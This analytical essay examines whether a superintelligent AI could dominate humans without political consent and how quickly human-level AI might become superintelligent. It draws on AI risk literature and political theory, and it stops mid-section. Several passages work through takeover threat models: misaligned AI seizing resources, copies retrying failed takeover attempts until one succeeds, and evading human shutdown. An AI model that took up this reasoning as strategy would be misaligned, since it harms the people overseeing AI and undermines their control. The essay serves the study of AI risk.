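# Could AI Dominate Humans Without Political Power, and How Fast Could Human-Level AI Become Superintelligent?

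## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do a good deal of mental work that only people could do ten years ago, and many of the largest AI organisations aim to match human ability across the board within the next decade. Researchers disagree about what would follow if they succeed. Some expect machines far more capable than any human organisation to arrive within months of that point, and think such machines could take control of human affairs whether or not anyone let them. Others doubt the speed, or doubt that intelligence alone brings control. The worry rests on an argument in three steps:

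1. People build human-level AI, which can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do, about as well as they do it.
2. Human-level AI soon leads to superintelligence, which outperforms not only the best individuals but large organisations of humans across most cognitive tasks.
3. A superintelligence could dominate humans without anyone granting it power.

A person can accept any two of these claims and reject the third. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible may still agree that it would improve fast if it existed, and that a superintelligence could rule by force. Someone else may expect both kinds of machine but think decades of slow work will separate them. A third person may accept both the machines and the timetable but hold that nobody, however clever, can rule without followers. The conclusion could also be true without the word "soon". A superintelligence that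 took forty years to arrive might dominate people as thoroughly as one that took forty days, but people would have more time to do something about it.

### Human-level AI

Many writers call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they define it differently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines an AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Today's systems beat people at some tasks and trail them at others, so the first system to reach the median person's level on every task will be far above it on many. "Human-level" therefore describes such a system's weakest abilities better than its abilities as a whole.

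Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect eight definitions of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND. Some of these definitions build in answers to questions that should stay open. One defines AGI as a system that can automate nearly all of AI research, which makes the start of rapid self-improvement part of the definition. Another requires a social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so a highly capable machine left unused in a laboratory would not qualify. Wording also changes forecasts a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 69 years later, in 2116.

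Part of the gap comes from confusing a system's existence with its use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, when it spreads into ordinary products, and when it visibly affects the economy. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Step 1 of the argument concerns only the system's existence.

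This premise could fail. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose position Sarma and colleagues summarise, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. If he is right and nobody finds a better method, human-level AI will not be built and the rest of the argument will not apply.

### Superintelligence and takeoff

The bar for superintelligence is much higher than most casual uses of the word suggest. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. A machine that only equalled the best human expert in every field would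 fall short of this standard.

Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is how much calendar time the transition takes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though even a four-year doubling would be faster growth than any in history. The two measures can give different results for the same events, since a laboratory might go from human-level AI to superintelligence in secret while the economy carried on much as before. The meaning of "slow takeoff" therefore depends on which measure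 a writer is using.

People who expect a quick transition from human-level AI to superintelligence usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this loop would end in an intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating growth in capability. But AI can keep improving AI for years without any acceleration if each round of research is harder than the last.

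Sarma and colleagues sort opinion on this into three camps. Believers in rapid takeoff think the loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks. Gradualists, including Christiano, expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with outsiders able to see each stage before the next begins. The third camp expects persistent bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas, and accepts that superintelligence might come a decade or more after AI can fully automate research. On this view, step 2 is false even if the other steps are true.

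The claim that AI will not stop at the human level is different from the claim that it will leave that level quickly. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists and engineers. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least for large collectives of AI systems, because programs can be copied exactly and sped up with better hardware. Neither claim establishes how far past the human level AI would be a year after reaching it.

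### Dominance, politics and consent

Dominance means a lasting ability to decide what happens to humans against their will, with no one able to reverse it. A dictator whose generals could depose him does not meet this standard, and neither does a machine that could destroy civilisation but would be destroyed along with it.

A related term, decisive strategic advantage, means a lead large enough for its holder to defeat all opposition combined. The holder may or may not use that lead, and how large it must be depends on who the opponents are. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, says that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since the holder may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones.

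Step 3 is the claim that a superintelligence could come to dominate humans without being granted power, which depends on what counts as a grant. A political mechanism is any way of gaining power that works through other people's recognition or cooperation, such as office, law, legitimacy, alliance, or persuasion. An AI uses a political mechanism if it wins over a cabinet, hires a workforce, or tricks an official into signing an order, because each requires a human to go along with it. An AI that breaks into a drone fleet's control system and turns the drones on their owners doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

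In this dispute, "consent" means cooperation or obedience that people could withhold, whether or not they approve of the ruler. This requires less than consent in the everyday sense. A conscript who marches because the army shoots deserters consents, since he could refuse and take the consequences, but a prisoner whom guards carry to his cell does not. This definition is useful here because it identifies where subjects have some leverage. They can disobey and so deprive a ruler of whatever their obedience provided.

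Step 3 fails if power always depends on channels of this kind. Patel (2026) leans toward this view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, tracing power to the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate. The definition of superintelligence does not resolve this objection, because outperforming a research field at research is different from ruling the people in it. Genewein and colleagues themselves stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Stretching "cognitive task" to include getting one's way with everybody would make step 3 true by definition, but we would learn nothing about machines from it.

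### Could AI gain power without humans losing it?

Talk of AI "gaining power" is also ambiguous. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes, from "power over", the ability to make others act as one chooses. This report also counts the ability to determine how others fare as "power over".

Confusing "power to" with "power over" makes a bad argument look good. The argument is that AI systems will seek power, because money, energy and computing are useful for almost any goal, and that whatever power one party gains, another loses, so humans will lose power. But the first premise is about power to, and the second is true only of power over. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before without anyone else having to lose, and her patients will be able to do more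 too.

AI could acquire enormous power while humans kept theirs. Bales argues that to show otherwise, one has to supply a link between AI gaining power and humans losing it, and he examines two possible links.

The first link is that an AI might want power over people as a means to other goals, since it could use their labour and stop them from switching it off or building a rival. This requires the AI's abilities to fall within what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it has little use for their labour and little to fear from them. He leaves open whether this zone exists. Even inside it, force might be a poor choice, because people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and trade often takes fewer resources than war to obtain what people produce.

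The other link involves resources rather than people. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and an AI that took enough of them would leave humans without what they need, even if it never gave a human an order. This argument doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require an AI with what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which stretch over long periods and large scales. A program whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, has no natural stopping point, unlike one that has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute.

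The difference matters for step 3. An AI can get human labour only if people obey it, which makes consent relevant again. It can take resources without anyone's obedience if it has some physical means of doing so, which makes taking resources the clearer case of dominance without politics.

Bales also distinguishes three ways for humans to lose out. Domination, in his sense, is illegitimate power over people, so a basketball coach who directs a willing team for the players' own good has power over them but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives for themselves. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over civilisation's direction. These can occur separately. Bales imagines humans who keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, which leaves humanity disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

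Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future. It is broader than dominance because it can happen through a gradual transfer of control as well as a seizure, and it need not end with a single ruler.

Bales closes with ten claims that bear on whether a takeover would radically disempower humanity. Four concern goals: some AI systems will have them, some of those goals will be broadly scoped, humans will not control them well enough, and seeking power will serve them. Three concern means: the systems will be more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. The last three concern the Goldilocks zone, the advantage of force over cooperation, and gaining power in settings where others lose by it. Not all ten have to be true. Bales thinks the case is fairly strong if one grants the extreme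 versions of the claims, but that the existing arguments for those versions are speculative. Voluntary handover is a political mechanism, so anyone who drops it to argue that AI could dominate without politics has to rely more on capability and numbers.

### Could, would and will

Whether an AI could dominate humans, whether it would want to, and whether it will are separate questions. A nuclear-armed state, for example, could destroy a small neighbour but have no wish to. The claim that an AI will dominate humans is the hardest to establish, because the AI would have to be able to do it, try, and overcome everyone who tried to stop it.

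The dispute over politics and intelligence is about whether AI could dominate humans. Whether it would want to is a separate question, which matters because developers do not yet know how to ensure that a capable system's goals respect human interests. An AI with misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what people want, might use an ability that a well-behaved one would not. It need not hate anyone, since power is useful for most goals.

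The answers influence one another. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, a takeover attempt would carry a risk of failure, and even a system with bad goals might choose not to try.

### Four positions

There are four positions, depending on whether one thinks takeoff would be quick or slow and whether AI could dominate humans. "Quick" here means weeks or months, and "slow" means years or decades.

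| | Dominance possible without politics | Dominance impossible without politics |
|---|---|---|
| Quick takeoff | One project's AI outpaces the rest of the world and can then overpower it. Holder: Eliezer Yudkowsky | Capability shoots up inside a laboratory, but the AI can rule only if people recognise or obey it. No holder placed |
| Slow takeoff | AI systems grow in skill, number and physical reach over many years, until they could overpower people. No holder placed | AI improves over many years and gains control over people only so far as they cooperate. No holder placed |

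Sarma and colleagues cite a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, for the scenario known as "FOOM", in which a single project rapidly leaves everyone else behind. Bales quotes the essay's remark that an AI need not hate you, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else", a use that would not require your cooperation.

Other writers are harder to place. Christiano's account of takeoff puts him in the lower row but does not determine his column. Bales regards the matter as unsettled. Patel seems to belong in the right-hand column, but he gives no speed for takeoff, and he accepts that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. He doubts that cleverness is the usual source of power, which is a much weaker claim than that dominance without politics is impossible. The impossibility claim has to rule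 out every non-political route, since a single one that works would refute it.

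## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

The best-known reason for thinking that a superintelligence could dominate humans is a comparison with animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Call this the species argument. It has four premises:

1. Humans control what happens to other animals.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent.
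3. Any other gap in intelligence of that size would have the same effect.
4. A superintelligence would be ahead of humans by a gap of that size.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would control humans. Few people dispute that humans control other animals, although their control over some, such as mosquitoes, is limited. Most of the disagreement is about whether intelligence explains that control and whether the explanation also applies to machines.

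### Are humans on top because they are clever?

Humans dominate the less intelligent chimpanzees, but other pairs of species do not show the same pattern. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, notes that chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which are less intelligent and quite often kill them. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, adds that elephants do not rule gnats. If intelligence generally brought control, the most intelligent animal in each forest would control the others. Humans look more like an exception, and may have crossed a threshold that no other animal has reached. There may be another threshold between humans and superintelligence, but the first is only weak evidence for it.

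The writer David Chapman doubts that intelligence explains human control. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes his book *Better without AI*, where he points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave humans a large advantage began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution. Human power also jumped at the start of the Industrial Revolution, though innate intelligence almost certainly did not.

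Grace makes the same point by imagining Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence, saved up over many generations, and from the banks, phones and trade that let strangers work together.

Another participant in the online discussion summarises further evidence from *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. European explorers, with brains as good as anyone's, died in places where local hunter-gatherers knew how to survive. Some isolated peoples lost the ability to make complex tools such as boats when their numbers fell too low to maintain the skill. Chimpanzees even beat humans on some tests of working memory.

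This is good evidence that a clever brain achieves little by itself. It is weaker evidence that intelligence doesn't matter, because chimpanzees had as long as humans to accumulate a culture and accumulated very little. Something about human minds, perhaps language or a talent for imitation, made the difference. Chapman's starting point may also be too stark, since early humans already cooked and ground their food using methods they had to learn from one another. Human intelligence seems to have brought power, but only after a very long delay and through large groups. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) similarly attributes the human lead as much to cultural evolution as to biological evolution.

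The natural reply is that AI would not have to wait for knowledge to accumulate. Training a human expert takes twenty or thirty years, and the expertise is lost when the expert dies. A developer can copy a trained AI system in minutes, and whatever one copy learns could in principle pass to the rest. Language models are also trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so they start with much of what humans took millennia to write down. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will easily beat people at drawing on humanity's stockpile of information and at coordinating with one another.

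I think this reply answers the objection about the long delay, but it doesn't restore the original comparison. Humans accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees barely do, whereas AI and humans would both accumulate it, largely from the same store. The AI's advantage would be speed, and it's hard to say how much that adds. One participant in the discussion imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expects to be lost after a few such days. They concede that the analogy works only if the world is already full of fast AI systems that are changing it.

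AI systems also may not keep their discoveries to themselves. Grace expects their owners to sell most of their intellectual work, so the results would add to the knowledge that everyone uses, much as a household sells its labour instead of building a private civilisation. An AI that wanted a lead over humanity would have to withhold discoveries from the people paying for them.

Vinding also argues that chimpanzees cannot understand human science or politics to any great extent, whereas humans have concepts, such as those of physics and computation, that would apply to any future intelligence. People could know that an AI needs electricity and chips even if they could not follow its plans. That knowledge might help them contain it, but would be far from enough to outwit it.

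### The most intelligent person who ever lived

In a May 2026 essay, Patel recalls being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel's definition basically equated intelligence with power, and he admits that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

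The claim that greater intelligence brings greater power is true by definition if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, just as step 3 would be if "cognitive task" included getting one's way. But the claim is empirical, and could be false, if intelligence means skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems, which is roughly what AI companies train and test for. It is a mistake to switch definitions partway through an argument.

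One way to defend the goal-achieving definition of intelligence is to compare people from the same starting point. One of Patel's readers says that the president of a stable nuclear power inherits enormous leverage that has little to do with his own thinking. A fair test would put Stalin and a gifted physicist into a thousand randomly chosen lives and count how often each got what he wanted. Nobody can run this test, and Stalin's career is a single result from an unusually favourable position.

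Patel's own claims are about the empirical version. He notes that physicists do not run the world, and that extreme power might correlate less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate.

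Patel also contrasts individuals with groups. The economist Garett Jones has argued that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how the nation fares. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers from intelligence, with people in smarter societies saving more, cooperating more, and building things that no individual could build. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked grave. Britain, however, had many people like him, which helped it acquire a global empire.

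### Is intelligence a weak input, or one input among several?

The first commenter on Patel's essay asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person presumably could not, so intelligence matters a good deal, even though the cleverest candidate rarely wins. Charisma, ambition and a taste for risk matter too, and someone strong in all these traits will usually beat someone strong in only one.

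Intelligence can make people more powerful even if the most intelligent people are not in charge. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a person's power is the sum of five equally important and unrelated traits, including intelligence, and that each trait follows a bell curve. The correlation between intelligence and power would then be about 0.45. The most powerful of eight billion people would have an expected IQ in the low 140s, and well over ten million people would be more intelligent. Making someone more intelligent without changing the other traits would still make that person more powerful.

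So the fact that physicists don't run the world shows less than Patel suggests. But the example also assumes that the traits add together to produce power, which he could reject. If they do, intelligence far outside the human range could make up for average charisma, ambition and other traits. If they multiply, a machine with no authority and no trust has no power, however intelligent it is. Patel's position needs something closer to multiplication. I don't know of evidence that settles which is right, and the answer may vary by task, since breaking into a computer requires much less trust than commanding an army.

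Several readers object that comparisons among humans are a poor guide to the power of a superintelligence. All humans have fairly similar brains, they say, so differences in money or position decide who wins, whereas a superintelligence would outmatch humans as humans outmatch lions. Grace anticipated this objection and thinks human abilities vary more than it allows. In chess, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while rough guesses put the gap between amateur play and random moves at anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. If the range among people can be as wide as the whole range below them, comparing people should reveal an overwhelming effect of intelligence if there is one. However, an IQ of 130 seems to raise a person's income by only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year compared with an average IQ. That is some evidence against a very large effect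 on income, but it covers a narrow range of intelligence, and income is a poor measure of the ability to take control by force.

A more damaging reply uses Patel's example of Britain. If one Trevithick cannot afford a grave but a country full of them can build an empire, people should compare humanity with a large group of AI systems. A commenter on a reposting of Patel's essay imagines thousands of copies of a very capable system, identical except for their immediate context, pursuing collective goals. Another reader argues that an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. Patel does not deny that such groups would be formidable. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, but in normal capitalist ways, which would leave them working through markets and property law.

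The reply is more convincing about the number of copies than about their unity, which rests on the assumption that copies would share goals and trust one another because they began as the same program. That is plausible for copies working on one task for one owner, but less so for copies that rival companies have instructed to defeat each other. Besides inventors, Britain also needed ships, taxes and soldiers who followed orders, which copies of a program do not have when their developer first switches them on.

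### How big would the advantage be?

Even if intelligence contributes a lot to power, a system slightly cleverer than the best human might not have much of an advantage. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant scientist, worked on it. She argues that people who imagine a single smarter-than-human machine quickly inventing better weapons are comparing one mind with the output of a whole society, an error she puts at a factor of about a hundred thousand.

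This is a strong reason to doubt that one system at around human level could overpower everyone. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could, because a superintelligence by definition outperforms large organisations as well as individuals. As Grace says, the outcome depends on the total amount of cognitive work that AI systems do and how much of it serves their own ends. They probably can't take over if their combined ability only slightly exceeds von Neumann's, but they probably can if it equals that of a million human civilisations.

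Headroom, the room for improvement above the human level, also limits how far AI can surpass people at a task. Some tasks have none, such as noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a careful person. People have been improving forks for centuries, and a superintelligence could not make one twice as good. Complexity can also limit improvement, as with weather, where even a far better forecaster would gain only a little extra warning. There is probably plenty of headroom where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators, and where the task is simply to think faster.

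Grace also counts many competitive tasks as having headroom, because being better than one's opponent helps however good both sides already are. Seizing power is competitive in this way, so we can learn little about it from limits on how well anyone can forecast the weather or design a fork. But some competitions reward things other than intelligence. Another participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who has visibly made it impossible to swerve can beat a much cleverer one, because the cleverer driver's best response is to swerve.

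Humans opposing the AI would also have tools, including less independent AI systems, and each improvement in those tools raises the level of ability a rebellious system would need. Grace uses art as an example: a system that paints quickly would have amazed people in 2015, but by late 2022 people had image generators of their own. The tools help only if they remain under human control and keep pace with the rebellious system. They may also suit slow, important decisions better than fast exchanges, because consulting a tool takes time.

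An AI might also lack other assets that help in gaining power, such as money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and people may deny these to a machine whose aims they can't check. Grace knows of no reason to believe the usual argument's assumption that an advantage in intelligence eventually beats an advantage in everything else. She still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she disagrees with people who think disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

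### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a more general approach, borrowing the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring another pilot achieves nothing. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task over a given period, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

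He lists five things that could limit what intelligence can achieve. Experiments take time because cells can grow only so fast. The necessary data may not exist, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until prediction fails. Laws, habits and governments slow progress. Physics also sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

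Amodei thinks these limits matter most in the short run. Over time, he expects AI to get around many of them, for instance by designing an experiment in a dish to replace one on live animals, or by building a bigger particle accelerator. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed, and calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even with such AI, he expects defeating most diseases to take five to ten years.

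Amodei's estimates are for an AI that does beneficial work and respects people's wishes, so they only partly apply to the question of dominance. An AI trying to seize control would not wait for clinical trials or regulatory approval. Amodei acknowledges this when he says that an unaligned AI brings the discussion back to risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he uses the same "country of geniuses" to describe the level of AI that worries him. But his other limits would still apply, because a hostile AI would also have to wait for factories to build what it designs and for experiments to produce data.

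In 2026 contributors to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, argued over whether Amodei believes in superintelligence. One claimed that he doesn't, if believing in it means thinking that returns to intelligence remain large well beyond the human level and that people can build machines that intelligent. Others answered that a country of geniuses is plainly a superintelligence and that Amodei expects it to change the world more slowly. They seem to be right to call it a superintelligence, since millions of fast copies of a mind better than a Nobel laureate's should meet even the demanding standard of Genewein and colleagues.

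The remaining disagreement is about the returns to intelligence. Amodei's critics pointed to the large differences among human minds, which all run on about twenty watts, and inferred that the limit must be far above us. They also doubted that a superintelligence would need nearly as many experiments as people do. Others replied that knowing the laws of physics doesn't tell you what a dog is, and that someone has to go and look. Both points seem correct to me, since a superintelligence might need far fewer observations than human scientists and still need some that take months. Participants also quoted an interview in which Amodei said that AI that didn't have to care about humans could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society. So part of the slowdown he expects comes from choosing to take humans into account.

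Other writers think the returns to greater intelligence may diminish quite close to the human level. The economist Noah Smith cites several of them in a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less than the last. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology, think human performance at many tasks is already near the limit that chance allows. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will.

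Smith thinks AI could be transformative even if Chollet is right about individual minds. People can manufacture more AI by building data centres, which they can't do with geniuses. AI may also exploit patterns too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. With sensors and cameras in a factory, it could even learn techniques that no one has written down. For example, the German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. Smith says nobody can steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread among the firm's employees.

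His examples suggest that machines may not need to be much cleverer than the cleverest person to dominate, because their number, speed and memory may be enough. But the examples also give a reason to doubt that machines would dominate, since people have to build the data centres and the factory's owners have to choose to install the cameras.

### Can a failed attempt be repeated?

Chance limits what intelligence can do, but how much chance matters depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a coin toss decides half of all contests and skill decides the rest. A player with perfect skill would win all the contests decided by skill and half the coin tosses, or 75% overall. Two equally skilled players would each win 50%.

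| | Equal skill | Perfect skill |
|---|---|---|
| One contest | 50% | 75% |
| Best of 101 contests | 50% | More than 99.9999% |
| Ten contests, where any loss is fatal | 0.1% | About 6% |

The perfect player loses a best-of-101 series only about once in thirty million times. If any loss is fatal, she has to win all ten contests in a row, and her chance of doing that is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 5.6%. Her skill makes her nearly sixty times as likely to survive as an ordinary player, but she will still probably die. To have an even chance of surviving, she would need luck to decide no more than about 13% of the contests.

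People who disagree about whether intelligence can overcome luck and friction may therefore be picturing different contests. Trading shares resembles the long series, as long as no single loss bankrupts the trader. A coup is more like the ten fatal rounds, because the plotters must recruit people, keep the plan secret and seize the right buildings, and a mistake at any stage may send them to prison.

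The sums assume that the contests are independent and that the player can't choose them. A clever player would avoid games of chance, wait for better odds, and prepare a way out. She might not need accurate forecasts, either. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot gas for nuclear fusion. The gas is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place with very fast corrections. An AI that could act, observe the result and adjust faster than people could respond might turn what looks like one big gamble into many small, reversible moves.

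Copies matter for the same reason. If a system with a 6% chance of success could fail without consequences and restart the ten-round campaign, it would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty campaigns. But it is unlikely to get fifty equally good chances, because people who discover one attempt will look for the next, change their passwords and perhaps disconnect the machines. Each failure should then lower its odds, unless the AI learns more from the failure than its opponents do.

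Because dominance is irreversible by definition, people have to defeat every serious attempt, while an AI whose copies survive its failures has to succeed only once. If a single failure led people to find and shut down every copy, the AI would be back in the ten-round game where any loss is fatal. Whether people could do that depends on how many copies there are, where they run, and whether the AI still needs people to keep its electricity on.

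## Does domination depend on consent?

Many political writers have argued that nobody can rule people who will not obey. Patel's view that power comes from authority and trust belongs to this tradition. If the argument holds for machines as well as human rulers, a superintelligence could dominate humans only while enough of them obeyed it.

The argument grew out of Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. Around 1550 La Boétie, a young Frenchman who became a judge, asked how a million people could serve one man, often a weak and cowardly one. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he needs other people to spy on his subjects and beat them. La Boétie concluded that nobody needs to fight a tyrant: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." According to Liberty Fund's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, the essay circulated privately but was too radical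 to be printed during his lifetime.

Later writers changed the details, but their arguments have roughly the same four premises:

1. A ruler is, in body and mind, about as strong as any other person.
2. Ruling many people takes far more strength than that, so the ruler must get the rest from others, who carry out orders, pay taxes and punish the disobedient.
3. Those other people could stop.
4. If enough of them stopped, the ruler could no longer rule.

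It follows that domination lasts only as long as enough people cooperate.

The argument that domination depends on consent assumes that rulers are no stronger than anyone else, though few writers state this premise. Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, states it in an extract published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), and remarks that it is so elementary that people often miss it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume relied on it too. He wrote in *Of the Original Contract* that a man's natural force amounts to strong limbs and courage, which would never be enough to make a whole people obey him. The premise has held for every human ruler, but it may not hold for an AI.

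Since consent here includes obedience under threat, it is almost trivially true that anyone who wants people to do something depends on their consent. The claim is interesting only if people could stop the ruler by refusing, which depends on who refuses.

### Whose consent does a ruler need?

La Boétie gives two answers. In the opening pages he tells the whole population that they could topple the tyrant just by giving him nothing. Later he describes what he calls the secret of domination. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and another six thousand under those govern the provinces and handle the money, until perhaps millions have some stake in the regime. The tyrant controls his subjects through other subjects, as a woodcutter splits a log with a wedge of the same wood. Such a tyrant could survive the hatred of every peasant, but he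 would be in trouble if his accomplices deserted him. La Boétie adds that guards killed more Roman emperors than they saved.

Hume also starts from the whole population in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He says that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he means people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that it has a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He argues that fear can't be the foundation, because nobody would fear a single man unless they thought others would obey him.

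But Hume then concedes that most people's opinion may not count. The sultan of Egypt could drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts" against their will. He only had to persuade his mamluks, the soldiers who controlled everyone else. Hume notes in another essay that a sultan could take the life or fortune of any individual but could not impose new taxes. A tax works only if a great many people pay it, whereas a few loyal guards are enough to kill one person.

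A modern version, called selectorate theory, models the allies' consent mathematically. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. It might be about half the voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers under a junta. Its members stay loyal as long as they expect to do better under this leader than under a rival.

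Suppose the coalition has *W* members and the selectorate has *S*. In the simplest version, someone who helps a rival to power has a *W*/*S* chance of joining the rival's coalition. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters and could draw them from 100,000 people, a deserter has a 1% chance of keeping his privileges. If only 2,000 people are eligible, his chance is 50%, and the dictator has to give him much more to stay. So a ruler always needs a coalition, but a ruler who can easily replace its members doesn't have to give them much. People outside the coalition have even less leverage, though the ruler may want their taxes and labour.

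Sharp's theory in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) gives ordinary people the most leverage. He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills, the habits and beliefs that make people obey, material resources, and the available punishments. He argues that each depends on cooperation, and that rulers need more cooperation when they want more detailed control. Even punishment works only if someone is willing to inflict it and the victim gives in. Soldiers regularly refuse to retreat even when they might die, and Sharp thinks civilians can likewise refuse to submit.

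In *On Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) defines power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". It belongs to a group and disappears when the group falls apart. Violence relies on implements, so up to a point it doesn't need many people. She argues that governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but that this advantage lasts only while soldiers are willing to use them, as in the Hungarian revolution, when the weapons changed hands within hours.

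Arendt concludes that violence can destroy power but can never create it. This follows largely from how she uses the words. If power means people acting together, a man who machine-guns a crowd gains no power even though he has killed them, so her conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. Her factual claim is that even a tyrant "needs helpers in the business of violence", though she admits that there may not be many of them.

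| Version | Whose consent the ruler needs |
|---|---|
| La Boétie | The population's, and above all that of the tyrant's accomplices |
| Hume | At the very least, the enforcers' |
| Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors | The allies' (the winning coalition) |
| Sharp | The population's, including police, soldiers and officials |
| Arendt | That of a group acting together, which for a tyrant may be a small number of enforcers |

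If rulers needed everyone's consent, ordinary people would have a veto, but that claim is hard to defend. It is much easier to show that rulers need enforcers, but that doesn't protect people whom the enforcers are happy to attack.

### What happens when people stop cooperating?

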